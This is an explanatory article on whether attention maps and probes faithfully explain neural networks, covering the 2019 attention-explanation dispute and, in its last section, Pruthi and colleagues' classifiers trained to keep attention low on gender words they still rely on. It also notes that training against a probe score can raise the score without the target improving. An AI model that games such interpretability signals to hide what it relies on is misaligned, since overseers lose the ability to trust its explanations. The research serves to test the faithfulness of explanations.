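# Attention maps as explanations and as controls, and what they still mean after steering

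## What attention maps, probes and steering are

An attention map is a set of numbers from inside a neural network that gives the weight of each part of the input at one step of the computation. People usually draw it as a heatmap. For example, when an image generator is given the prompt "a frog on a bench", it computes a weight for the word "frog" in every region of the picture. If someone lays those weights over the finished picture, a bright patch will usually cover the animal, and it can naturally be read as the place where the network put the frog. An engineer can also brighten the patch on purpose, by writing high numbers into the map or by altering the half-finished picture until the numbers rise. The heatmap may then look exactly as it did before, but whether it still means the same thing depends on what it meant before the change, which depends on how attention works.

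Attention maps are the best known of several internal signals that people both read and change. Researchers began using attention weights as explanations soon after the attention mechanism appeared, and since 2019 they have argued over whether the weights are valid explanations. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveys this debate. Other signals come from probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property, such as correctness, from a model's activations.

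### Queries, keys and values

A language model cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector, a list of numbers, for each position in the text. Attention is the step at which positions exchange information. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and defined attention as

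$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The network uses learned matrices to compute three further vectors from the vector at each position: a query, a key and a value. It scores how well two positions match by multiplying the query of one with the key of the other, entry by entry, and adding up the products. A high score means a good match. $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, one per row, so $QK^{T}$ contains the score of every pair. The network divides these scores by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a query, because long vectors would otherwise produce huge scores and make training stall.

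The softmax turns scores into shares. It raises the constant $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total for that query:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik})}$$

The result $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. It lies between 0 and 1, and the weights from one position sum to 1. The output at position $i$ is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

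Each layer of a transformer runs several of these computations in parallel. Each computation is called an attention head and has its own matrices, and therefore its own attention weights. The original transformer had eight heads per layer. The base version of BERT, a 2018 language model used in much of the early research, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 maps for a single sentence. A single attention map presented for a sentence is therefore either one of these maps or an average of several.

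In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same input, such as the words of one text, while in cross-attention the queries come from one input and the keys and values from another. The frog map shows cross-attention, with queries from image regions and keys and values from the words of the prompt. Each region's weights over the words sum to 1, so one word's weight there can rise only if another's falls. A bright patch means that "frog" has a large share of the weight in that region, which leaves less for "bench" and the rest of the prompt.

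### Large weights on small vectors

What a word adds to the output is its weight times its value vector, so a heatmap of weights leaves out one of the two factors. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead. A head that gathers information from just two words is enough to see the difference:

| | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight × vector | Length |
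|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 0.9 | (1, 0) | (0.9, 0) | 0.9 |
| Second word | 0.1 | (0, 20) | (0, 2) | 2.0 |

The output is (0.9, 2). On a heatmap the first word would be nine times as bright as the second, but the second contributes more than twice as much.

Such a gap in vector length is rare among ordinary words. In BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues found that lengths within a head typically stay within about 22 percent of their average. The exception they found is the marker between two passages of text. BERT's heads give this marker very large weights, but its vectors are short where its weights are high (the rank correlation is −0.69), so it contributes little. That would explain why, in earlier work they cite, changing the weights on the marker hardly affected BERT's predictions.

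Newer language models treat the first token of a text in much the same way. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, report that on a typical prompt almost 80 percent of the attention in the 405-billion-parameter Llama model goes to the marker that opens the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Barbero and colleagues argue that the sink lets a head leave the output almost unchanged. The head's weights must sum to 1 even when no word is relevant, but it can put most of that weight on a token whose value vector is too short to have much effect. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, found that across five open models, the median length of the first token's value vector was between 0.05 and 0.30 of the typical length in the same head. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1,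 the word with the smaller weight contributes more only if this ratio is below one ninth. The table uses 0.05; at 0.30 the heavily weighted token would still contribute more.

Length is not quite the whole story either, because vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore add direction. For an output vector $o$, they define the contribution of position $j$ as

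$$c_{ij}=\alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\,\cos(o_i,v_j)$$

where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. Contributions sum to 1, as attention weights do, but they can be negative. In the two-word example they come to 0.17 and 0.83, against attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Cunningham and Muça Cirone then tested four measures on four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They removed the tokens that each measure ranked highest and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting text. Raw attention weights did worst at picking out the tokens that mattered. Multiplying by vector length helped, and adding direction brought the largest improvement. They left sinks out of the removals, so the poor showing of raw attention does not come from sinks alone.

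Researchers disagree about how inert a sink is. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports a negligible loss of performance after setting the first token's value vector to zero in every head. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's predictions got steadily worse as they shrank the same vector. They conclude that the sink counteracts the other tokens and cancels noise from many small weights. On either account, the brightest column of the heatmap doesn't show where the content came from.

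### Mixed positions and interchangeable maps

Stacking layers creates a second difficulty. In the first layer, a weight on the position of "frog" is a weight on the word "frog". After that layer, the vector at that position also includes information from other words, and the next layer mixes these vectors again. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) estimated how much of each vector in BERT still comes from the word at its own position. The median share was 30.6 percent after the first layer and 10.7 percent after the last. In the last two layers, some other word contributed more than the position's own word at 30 percent of positions.

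In later layers, an attention heatmap can be a poor guide to which words a model's output depends on. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They replaced the words of each sentence one at a time with a placeholder and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. This is an ablation, which means removing or blocking part of the input or the model to measure how much the output depends on it. In the first layer, the attention weights ranked the words much as the ablation did, with an average rank correlation of 0.69. In layers two to six, the correlation was between −0.11 and 0.29.

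Abnar and Zuidema recovered much of the lost information by combining layers. Their method, attention rollout, averages each map with an identity matrix because every layer also passes its input along unchanged. It then multiplies the maps from the bottom layer up. At the sixth layer, the correlation rose to 0.71. The method did not work as well on a larger pre-trained model that classified the sentiment of sentences. There, raw attention and rollout both had correlations near 0.1 with a gradient-based measure of importance.

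Brunner and colleagues also proved that when a text has more tokens than a head's value vectors have entries (64 in BERT), infinitely many different maps give exactly the same output. For example, if three words have the single numbers 0, 1 and 2 as their values, weights of 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. The middle word is nearly dark on the first heatmap and bright on the second. The network still computes one definite map for each input, so maps are not arbitrary, but even a large change to a map can leave the output exactly the same.

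### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most of the work on steering by attention uses diffusion models, image generators that start from noise and remove it over many steps. Hua, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention in Diffusion Model*, survey the designs. For training, one takes an image $x_0$ and blends it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

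The number $\bar\alpha_t$ (unrelated to the attention weights) falls toward 0 as the step number $t$ grows, so a late $x_t$ is almost pure noise. The network is trained to predict $\epsilon$ from $x_t$ by reducing the squared error of its prediction. To make a new image, the program runs the process backwards. It starts from pure noise and repeatedly uses the network to predict the noise, removing part of it each time, until a clean image remains.

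Stable Diffusion and many related models do this on a compressed version of the image, which takes much less computation than working on pixels. The compressed, partly denoised image at a given step is the latent, and a decoder turns the last latent into a picture. The prompt enters through cross-attention at every step, while self-attention among image regions helps keep the picture coherent. The network therefore computes many frog maps, one per head, per layer and per step. In the earliest steps, it computes them from a latent that is still mostly noise.

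### Activations and probes

Activations are the numbers that a network computes internally while it processes an input, and the term usually refers to the vectors at each position. To test whether activations contain information about some property, such as whether an answer is correct, a researcher can run the model on many examples with known labels, save an activation vector $h$ for each, and fit a small classifier, called a probe, to these vectors. The simplest probe is a weighted sum, $w\cdot h+b$, with a threshold. Brunner and colleagues fitted something close to a probe, a linear map from BERT's last-layer activations back to the input words. It identified 93 percent of the words, even though the median word accounted for only about a tenth of the vector at its position.

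A probe can also take attention as its input. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the strength of attention sinks to detect hallucinations (fabricated statements in a model's output). The features that mattered for detection seemed mainly to pick out sinks with larger value vectors, which fits the arithmetic of the two-word example.

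Attention weights are part of the network's computation, because the network multiplies its value vectors by them. A probe's score, by contrast, is computed outside the network, which does not use it. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but does not by itself show that the output depends on it.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of explanations that are often confused. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model's output depended on, and plausible if people find it convincing. They illustrate the danger of plausible but unfaithful explanations with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that sounds right but has little to do with how the model reached its prediction.

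People cannot tell which heatmaps are faithful by looking at them. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation measures its plausibility rather than its faithfulness, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. The frog map is very plausible, but that is no evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg instead treat a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input mattered. Researchers can test that claim with ablation, by erasing the parts the map marks as important and seeing whether the output changes.

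One weakness of the test, as Bastings and Filippova (2020) note in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, is that a text with a word removed may be unlike anything the model saw in training, so the output may change because the input is strange and not because the missing word was important. Other tests make different assumptions and can give different results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will be faithful everywhere, and would rather ask how faithful it is for a given model, task and kind of input.

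### What a signal can support, and how people act on it

"The map shows the frog" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

- The signal records what the network computed. Unaltered attention weights do this by construction.
- The signal predicts what an ablation would do, such as removing "frog" from the prompt.
- The signal locates something in the output. For this one compares the bright patch with an outline of the animal in the finished picture.
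- Changing the signal changes the output. The only way to find out is to change it.

The weights 0.9 and 0.1 in the two-word example record the head's computation exactly, but they predict poorly what removing either word would do. Similarly, an attention map for "frog" could trace the animal perfectly and still fail to predict the effect of removing the word, because the vector for "bench" can carry some of the meaning of "frog" by the time it reaches the image generator.

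The most direct way to act on a signal is to overwrite it. The program replaces the attention weights the network computed with others, such as the map from a different picture. The layer uses the new weights in its sum, so the map still accurately records the weights the layer used. However, it no longer shows how the network matched words to regions, because the new weights were not computed from this picture's queries and keys.

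Steering can also work on the material from which the network computes the signal. In a diffusion model this is called guidance. One chooses a loss $L$, a number that is high when the map looks wrong, and at each step moves the latent $z$ a little in the direction that lowers it:

$$z' = z-\eta\,\nabla_z L$$

Here $\eta$ sets the step size. The network then recomputes its queries from the new latent, so the map again comes from matching queries to keys, but on a latent that someone has adjusted to produce that map. The counterpart in a language model is to add a vector to the activations while the model writes, $h'=h+c\,v$, where $v$ is a direction associated with some trait and $c$ sets the strength.

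Both of these leave the network's parameters unchanged, and their effect ends with the run. Training changes the parameters, so its effect lasts. A developer can add a penalty to the training loss so that the network learns to keep the signal low or high while it learns its task. The developer can also use the signal as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a probe scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Both methods also change the activations that the signal summarizes, so a probe fitted before such training has not been tested on the network that results.

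Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people optimize for it. Even if a probe score correlated with correct answers when researchers only read it, training that rewards the score may raise it without making more answers correct. Checking for this requires a measurement of the outcome that played no part in the steering or training. In the frog example, researchers could ask someone who has never seen the heatmap what is sitting on the bench.

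## The 2019 dispute over attention in text classifiers

By 2019, papers on language processing often printed attention heatmaps and treated the highlighted words as the reasons for a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had formally tested this assumption. They admitted in a footnote that one of them had presented attention as a way to interpret models. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace's experiments in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Both pairs used nearly the same classifiers and data, so readers can follow the dispute experiment by experiment.

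### One attention layer over a recurrent network

The classifiers were BiLSTMs, a type of recurrent network. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates a vector that works as a running memory. A BiLSTM contains two such readers, one going forwards from the first word and one going backwards from the last, and it joins their vectors at each word. The joined vector at word $t$ is the hidden state $h_t$, and it can contain information from the whole text. A single attention layer then gives each hidden state a weight $\alpha_t$, and an output layer turns the weighted sum into a probability:

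$$\hat y=\sigma\Big(\theta\cdot\sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ is a learned vector, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Unlike in BERT, each text has exactly one heatmap.

Most of the tasks had two possible answers. The classifiers sorted film reviews (the IMDB dataset) and single sentences from reviews (SST) into positive and negative, newsgroup posts into baseball and hockey (20 Newsgroups), and articles into world and business news (AG News). Two more tasks, recognizing diabetes and telling acute from chronic anemia, used hospital discharge summaries of about 2,000 words each. Jain and Wallace also tested question answering and inference between sentences, but Wiegreffe and Pinter used only the tasks with two answers.

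### Attention against other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

They checked whether attention agreed with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient is the rate at which the prediction changes when the input for a word changes slightly, and they computed it with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out deletes one word at a time and measures how much the prediction changes. They compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table gives the average $\tau$, with a range where the two classes differ.

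| Dataset | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |

A correlation of 0.37 means that attention and the gradient rank about 68 percent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent by chance. The figure for 20 Newsgroups is about 55 percent.

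For the last column, Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a simpler layer that processes each word separately, so each hidden state contains only its own word. The correlation between attention and the gradient was then at least 0.65 on all seven two-way tasks. This suggests that the recurrent layer causes the weaker correlation in the BiLSTM. It mixes information across words before the attention layer weights them, much as Brunner and colleagues found in BERT, though here a single layer is enough.

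Jain and Wallace grant that irrelevant words may have lowered the rank correlations, since a long text has hundreds of them, ranked in arbitrary order. But the same noise affects the gradient and leave-one-out scores, and on nearly every dataset those two measures agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with attention. Jain and Wallace also acknowledge that attention may still agree with the other measures about the few most important words.

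### Shuffled weights and searched weights

To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled a text's attention weights among its words, kept everything else fixed, including the hidden states, and computed the prediction again. They did this 100 times per text and took the median change in the prediction. In many texts the prediction hardly changed, even when one word had held most of the weight. In one negative film review, "waste" had the largest weight, and the classifier put the probability of a positive review at 0.01. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006.

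They then searched on purpose for the most different map that would leave the prediction in place. If $\hat\alpha$ is the original map and $\tilde\alpha$ the alternative, the search for a single alternative is

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \text{JSD}(\tilde\alpha,\hat\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha),\hat y(\hat\alpha)\big)\le\epsilon$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two sets of weights are. It is 0 for identical maps and about 0.69 for maps that put their weight on entirely different words. Swapping weights of 0.9 and 0.1 between two words gives 0.37. With two classes, the total variation distance (TVD) is the change in the predicted probability. Jain and Wallace set the limit $\epsilon$ to 0.01 for classification, and in practice replaced the strict limit with a heavy penalty for exceeding it.

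For the film review, the alternative attention map put its weight on "was" instead of "waste", but the prediction was still 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that a reader who saw only the second heatmap would explain the classifier's behavior quite differently, and that the two words cannot both be responsible. Across the datasets, they found many texts with alternative maps close to the maximum distance from the original.

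The diabetes task was an exception, but only for patients the classifier judged to have diabetes. In their summaries, shuffling the weights changed the prediction greatly, and it was hard to find very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in such a summary almost determine the prediction, so it drops when weight moves away from them. In summaries without such words, they could rearrange the weights almost freely with little effect on the prediction.

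### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter called the correlation experiments convincing and did not contest them. Their objections concern the shuffling and the search.

They objected that the attention layer computes the weights from the hidden states, and that it learned to do so together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from that layer and optimized them separately for every text, so they had not shown that any trained network would produce such maps. The search was also very permissive, because an average IMDB review has 179 weights that can be adjusted to match a single number. Jain and Wallace had conceded that their alternative maps might be unlikely under the attention layer.

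Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that a prediction can have more than one explanation, so a second attention map that leads to the same prediction does not make the first one false. They wrote that people use attention as an explanation, not as *the* explanation.

Wiegreffe and Pinter backed this up with four tests. The first checked whether the classifiers needed attention at all. They trained new classifiers in which every word always had the same weight, and compared their F1 scores with the originals. F1 is a measure of accuracy that combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The score fell from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News. They dropped both news datasets from the rest of their study, since "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". That removes part of the evidence against attention, but it doesn't give readers a reason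 to trust a heatmap from an AG News classifier, because learned weights add almost nothing to the score there.

Next they measured how much attention maps vary without any deliberate attempt to change them, by training eight classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. The maps were similar on SST but differed widely on summaries of patients without diabetes. This makes it less surprising that Jain and Wallace found distant alternatives for those texts. It also means that retraining the same classifier could produce a different heatmap for the same patient.

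### An adversary with its own weights

The most direct answer to the objection about free-standing weights was to train a complete network to produce different maps. Wiegreffe and Pinter took an ordinary classifier $b$ and trained an adversary $a$ to copy its predictions while moving its attention as far away as possible. For each text the loss was

$$\mathcal L=\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

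KL is another measure of the distance between two sets of attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the adversary is rewarded for increasing that distance. The adversary's maps all come from one set of parameters that has to work for every text, unlike the maps from the per-text search.

Such adversaries exist. On IMDB, one had an F1 score of 0.905, as good as the original's 0.902, even though its attention maps were an average distance of 0.615 from the original's. The diabetes classifier's attention was harder to change without lowering the score. An average distance of 0.409 did not lower it, but at 0.646 it had dropped from 0.775 to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that most of their results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. They add that the per-text search had exaggerated how easy it is, because it reached greater distances with less effect on predictions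 than any whole network could.

The objection to the method was therefore right, but it only partly supported using heatmaps as explanations, because on IMDB a network that computes its own attention weights in the normal way can give nearly the same predictions as the original model with a very different map.

In their remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter used maps as guides for a simpler network. This network processes each word without any context and then combines the words using weights that someone else has supplied. If a map points to words that are informative in themselves, the simple network should do well with it. These are the F1 scores:

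| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the ordinary BiLSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the BiLSTM's weights are far from arbitrary. It performed poorly with the adversarial weights on three of the datasets, and on SST and IMDB it did worse with them than with uniform weights. On anemia, it did as well with the adversarial weights as with the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the dataset's many positive cases and handful of telling words, which left the adversary's attention maps closer to the original than on the other datasets.

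This test shows that ordinary training directs attention to useful words, but not that the BiLSTM's own prediction depended on them. On IMDB, the adversary scores 0.905, but the simple network scores 0.700 when given the adversary's weights. The adversary must therefore be getting much of its evidence from hidden states at positions whose words have little to do with the classification. Its heatmap would direct a reader to the wrong words, even though the adversary computed and used exactly the weights it displays.

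Wiegreffe and Pinter say that whether the objection about multiple explanations succeeds depends on what one expects from an explanation. If it only has to be plausible, a second map is no argument against the first. If it has to be faithful, they regard Jain and Wallace's demand as well defined, and they concluded that their own adversarial results should make researchers hesitate to look for one true explanation in the weights. A middle position seems the most accurate, in which the original map is still a correct record of the computation, but the alternative shows that the prediction did not depend on that particular division of the weight.

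### Why a different map can give the same answer

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, found a simple reason for the results in the arithmetic of the output layer. Because that layer is linear and the weights sum to 1, the score that goes into $\sigma$ is a weighted average of the scores that each hidden state would get on its own:

$$\theta\cdot\sum_t\alpha_t h_t=\sum_t\alpha_t\,(\theta\cdot h_t)$$

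Suppose the hidden states of a negative review have scores of −4.5, −4.6 and −4.7. Any attention weights will give an average in that range, so the probability of a positive review will be between 0.009 and 0.011. The attention map can vary freely with little effect on the prediction because the scores are nearly equal. Now suppose a 1,000-word summary has one hidden state with a score of 6 and 999 with a score of −4. The probability is 0.99 with a weight of 0.9 on the state that scores 6, but 0.02 with uniform weights.

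Tutek and Šnajder checked this by feeding hidden states to the output layer one at a time. On AG News, a single hidden state gave the correct class an average probability of 0.89, so nearly every hidden state already contained the answer. The average was 0.71 on SST, 0.63 on IMDB and 0.57 on anemia, not much above a neutral 0.5. The attention weights mattered more where single hidden states contained less of the answer. Shuffling the weights lowered F1 (out of 100) by 3.9 points on AG News, 5.0 on SST, 13.4 on IMDB and 22.4 on anemia. On diabetes, every change to the weights reduced the score to 0. The classifiers depended more on their attention weights than the 2019 examples might suggest, at least on the longer texts.

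Tutek and Šnajder addressed the same cause with a training penalty that keeps each hidden state close to the vector of its own word. The IMDB score with ordinary attention fell only from 88.3 to 87.1, but shuffling the weights now lowered the score by 43.3 points instead of 13.4. Adding recurrent layers had the opposite effect. With three layers and no penalty, shuffling lowered the IMDB score by only 1.4 points, though they describe these experiments as preliminary.

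An independent study, *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019), had already applied an easier test. It examined only whether the weights rank the hidden states correctly, leaving aside how hidden states relate to words. Serrano and Smith used classifiers with five or ten classes, for example for review ratings. They set chosen attention weights to zero and rescaled the others to sum to 1 again. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink to a size that the output layer never received in training.

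When Serrano and Smith removed the single highest attention weight, the output usually changed more than when they removed a random one. But in classifiers that attend over the sentences of a text, of which there are usually ten or fewer, at least 84 percent of decisions stayed the same after either removal. They then removed hidden states one by one until the decision changed, first in order of attention and then in order of the gradient. In every network that mixed information across words before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In networks without this mixing, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better. This matches what Jain and Wallace saw with their averaging encoder in a different kind of test.

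A later rerun, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022), found more support for attention as an explanation. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang ranked the hidden states in each text by attention weight, grouped those of the same rank across a dataset, and estimated how much each group reveals about the classifier's output. In BiLSTMs with the kind of attention layer used in the main 2019 experiments, higher-ranked groups generally revealed more, with an average rank correlation of 0.92. With the dot-product attention used in transformers, the average over three kinds of network was only 0.45.

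Wen and colleagues also trained adversaries by Wiegreffe and Pinter's recipe, and the correlation fell by at most 0.09. So even an adversary's high attention weights tend to fall on informative hidden states. Together with the poor results of adversarial weights as guides, this suggests that attention is a better guide to the hidden states it weights than to the input words. However, the measure describes whole datasets and is little help in interpreting an individual heatmap. It also doesn't contradict Serrano and Smith, since removing an informative hidden state changes nothing if many others contain the same information.

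### Why not use the gradient?

Bastings and Filippova questioned the purpose of the whole dispute. They observed that most papers in it were about which input words mattered most for a prediction, and that the person who wants to know this is usually a developer, for whom faithfulness matters more than plausibility. Saliency methods, such as leave-one-out and several methods based on gradients, are designed for this purpose. They follow the whole computation from the input words to the output, while an attention weight describes a single point along the way. Bastings and Filippova found it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients themselves, which common software can compute with one line of code.

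A plain gradient is not quite the right tool either. It measures sensitivity, meaning how much the output would change if a word's vector changed. To estimate what the word actually contributed, one multiplies the gradient by the vector $x_i$ of the word that is there:

$$s_i=\nabla_{x_i}f(x)\cdot x_i$$

Unlike an attention weight, this score can be negative, so it can mark an input as evidence against the answer. In a review that praises the service and calls the food garbage, for example, both phrases may deserve attention, but only the second supports a negative verdict. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) removed the input with the highest attention weight and checked whether the model became less confident in its answer, as one would expect if that input had supported it. The model instead became more confident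 in 31 percent of cases on a dataset of Yelp reviews, 28 percent on AG News and 40 percent in a task with questions about images. In those cases, the removed input had been evidence against the answer. When Liu and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by its gradient, these rates fell to 2, 3 and 6 percent.

Saliency methods have faults too. Bastings and Filippova mention that some give unreliable results, and that a list of word scores can explain a deep network only in a narrow sense. They also stress that the role of attention inside a model remains worth studying. In a 2021 comparison, summarized in a survey by Bibal and colleagues, Neely and colleagues found that various saliency methods agreed only slightly with one another, so they rejected agreement between methods as a criterion. This weakens but does not refute the one result that both sides of the 2019 dispute had accepted,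 because leave-one-out directly measures what happens when a word is removed, and attention in the BiLSTMs predicted that poorly.

### How far the results carry

Much of the dispute rests on experiments with classifiers that read a single text, and Bibal and colleagues report that this choice matters. Vashishth and colleagues found in 2019 that attention in such classifiers works like a simple gate on the hidden states. In tasks that relate two texts, such as translation, changing the learned weights seriously reduced performance, and attention agreed with other measures of importance. *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) found that results differed even between kinds of words. When the system was producing function words such as "the", replacing the learned weights with uniform ones preserved the output most often. For content words, setting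 only the highest weight to zero worked better. Random shuffling, the method from the classifier experiments, succeeded less often than either.

Bibal and colleagues see little common ground in the literature that followed. Many papers base their claims on one or two tasks they chose themselves, with different networks around the attention layer. Some researchers now run their own tests rather than wait for the dispute to be settled. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), on predicting which laws apply to a court case, cites both sides and then removes the most-attended sentences to see whether the predictions change. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats attention maps as a source of plausible hypotheses that researchers must then test by intervening in the model.

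Comparing two of the experiments above reveals a pitfall of intervening by overwriting attention weights. Tutek and Šnajder gave uniform weights to classifiers that were already trained, while Wiegreffe and Pinter trained classifiers with uniform weights from the start. The networks differed slightly in size, but both experiments used the same uniform attention map. The table shows how many points F1 fell under each procedure compared with learned attention.

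| Dataset | Uniform weights imposed after training | Uniform weights during training |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| SST | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 9.8 | 0.8 |
| IMDB | 10.0 | 2.3 |
| Anemia | 21.6 | 3.9 |
| Diabetes | score falls to 0 | 6.9 |

Training fits the hidden states and the output layer to the weights that the attention layer supplies. When someone swaps in other weights afterwards, the rest of the network is still fitted to the old ones. The swap tests whether the finished network's output depends on receiving the original weights, so Ju and colleagues, whom Bibal and colleagues also cite, go too far in saying that the result no longer counts as a trained model and that such manipulation is meaningless. It doesn't show what the network would have learned with another map. A classifier trained with uniform weights throughout reached an F1 score of 0.706 at recognizing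 diabetes in discharge summaries, although the first column alone would suggest that the task requires the right attention weights.

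## Training a classifier to give low attention to words it uses

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a classifier to make its whole attention map differ from another classifier's. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to keep attention low on chosen words. In their main experiment, these were words that reveal gender, such as "he", "she" and "Ms.". Because training penalized any attention on these words, low attention on "she" doesn't show whether the prediction still depends on the word, though in an ordinary classifier it might suggest that gender hardly affected the prediction.

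### Accuracy with the words removed

The classifiers labeled short biographies as describing either a surgeon or another kind of physician. Pruthi and colleagues kept only about a tenth of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons, which made gender a strong clue. A BiLSTM trained on the full texts correctly classified 96.4 percent of the test biographies, compared with 93.3 percent when it was trained on the same texts without the gender words.

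This second figure is a baseline for judging whether a classifier relies on the gender words. A classifier that ignores them can use only the remaining text, so it should score no higher than about 93.3 percent. If a classifier with almost no attention on the gender words still scores 96.4 percent, it must be getting information from them. The comparison doesn't involve attention weights, so a penalty on those weights cannot distort it.

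A better network may exceed this baseline by finding more clues in the remaining text. BERT reached 95.0 percent without the gender words. The gap for the BiLSTM is also small, about 156 of the 5,037 test biographies, and it doesn't show which predictions depended on gender. Pruthi and colleagues therefore added an artificial task with a much wider gap. They labelled Wikipedia biographies as male or female only by their pronouns, so a classifier that uses the pronouns can be right every time. Without them, the BiLSTM was right 63.3 percent of the time.

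### What the penalty rewards

The training loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal L'=\mathcal L-\lambda\log\Big(1-\sum_{i\in I}\alpha_i\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the ordinary classification loss, $I$ is the set of positions of the chosen words, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is the total attention weight on the chosen words. The penalty is 0 when that total is 0 and $0.69\lambda$ when it is 0.5, and it grows without limit as the total approaches 1.

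The penalty depends only on this total. It doesn't limit how the network distributes the rest of its attention, what the hidden states contain, or how long the vectors are. The classification loss still falls whenever gender helps the network answer correctly, so the network with the lowest combined loss is one that uses the gender words without giving them attention weight.

The table shows accuracy and total attention on the chosen words, both in percent, for $\lambda=0.1$. BERT's attention figures are averages over its heads.

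| Task and network | Accuracy without the words | Accuracy, no penalty | Attention, no penalty | Accuracy, penalty | Attention, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, BiLSTM | 93.3 | 96.4 | 50.3 | 96.4 | 0.08 |
| Occupation, BERT | 95.0 | 97.2 | 13.9 | 97.2 | 0.01 |
| Gender from pronouns, BiLSTM | 63.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | below 0.000001 |
| Sentiment, BiLSTM | 49.1 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 60.6 | 0.04 |
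| Sentiment, BERT | 50.4 | 90.8 | 59.0 | 90.9 | below 0.01 |

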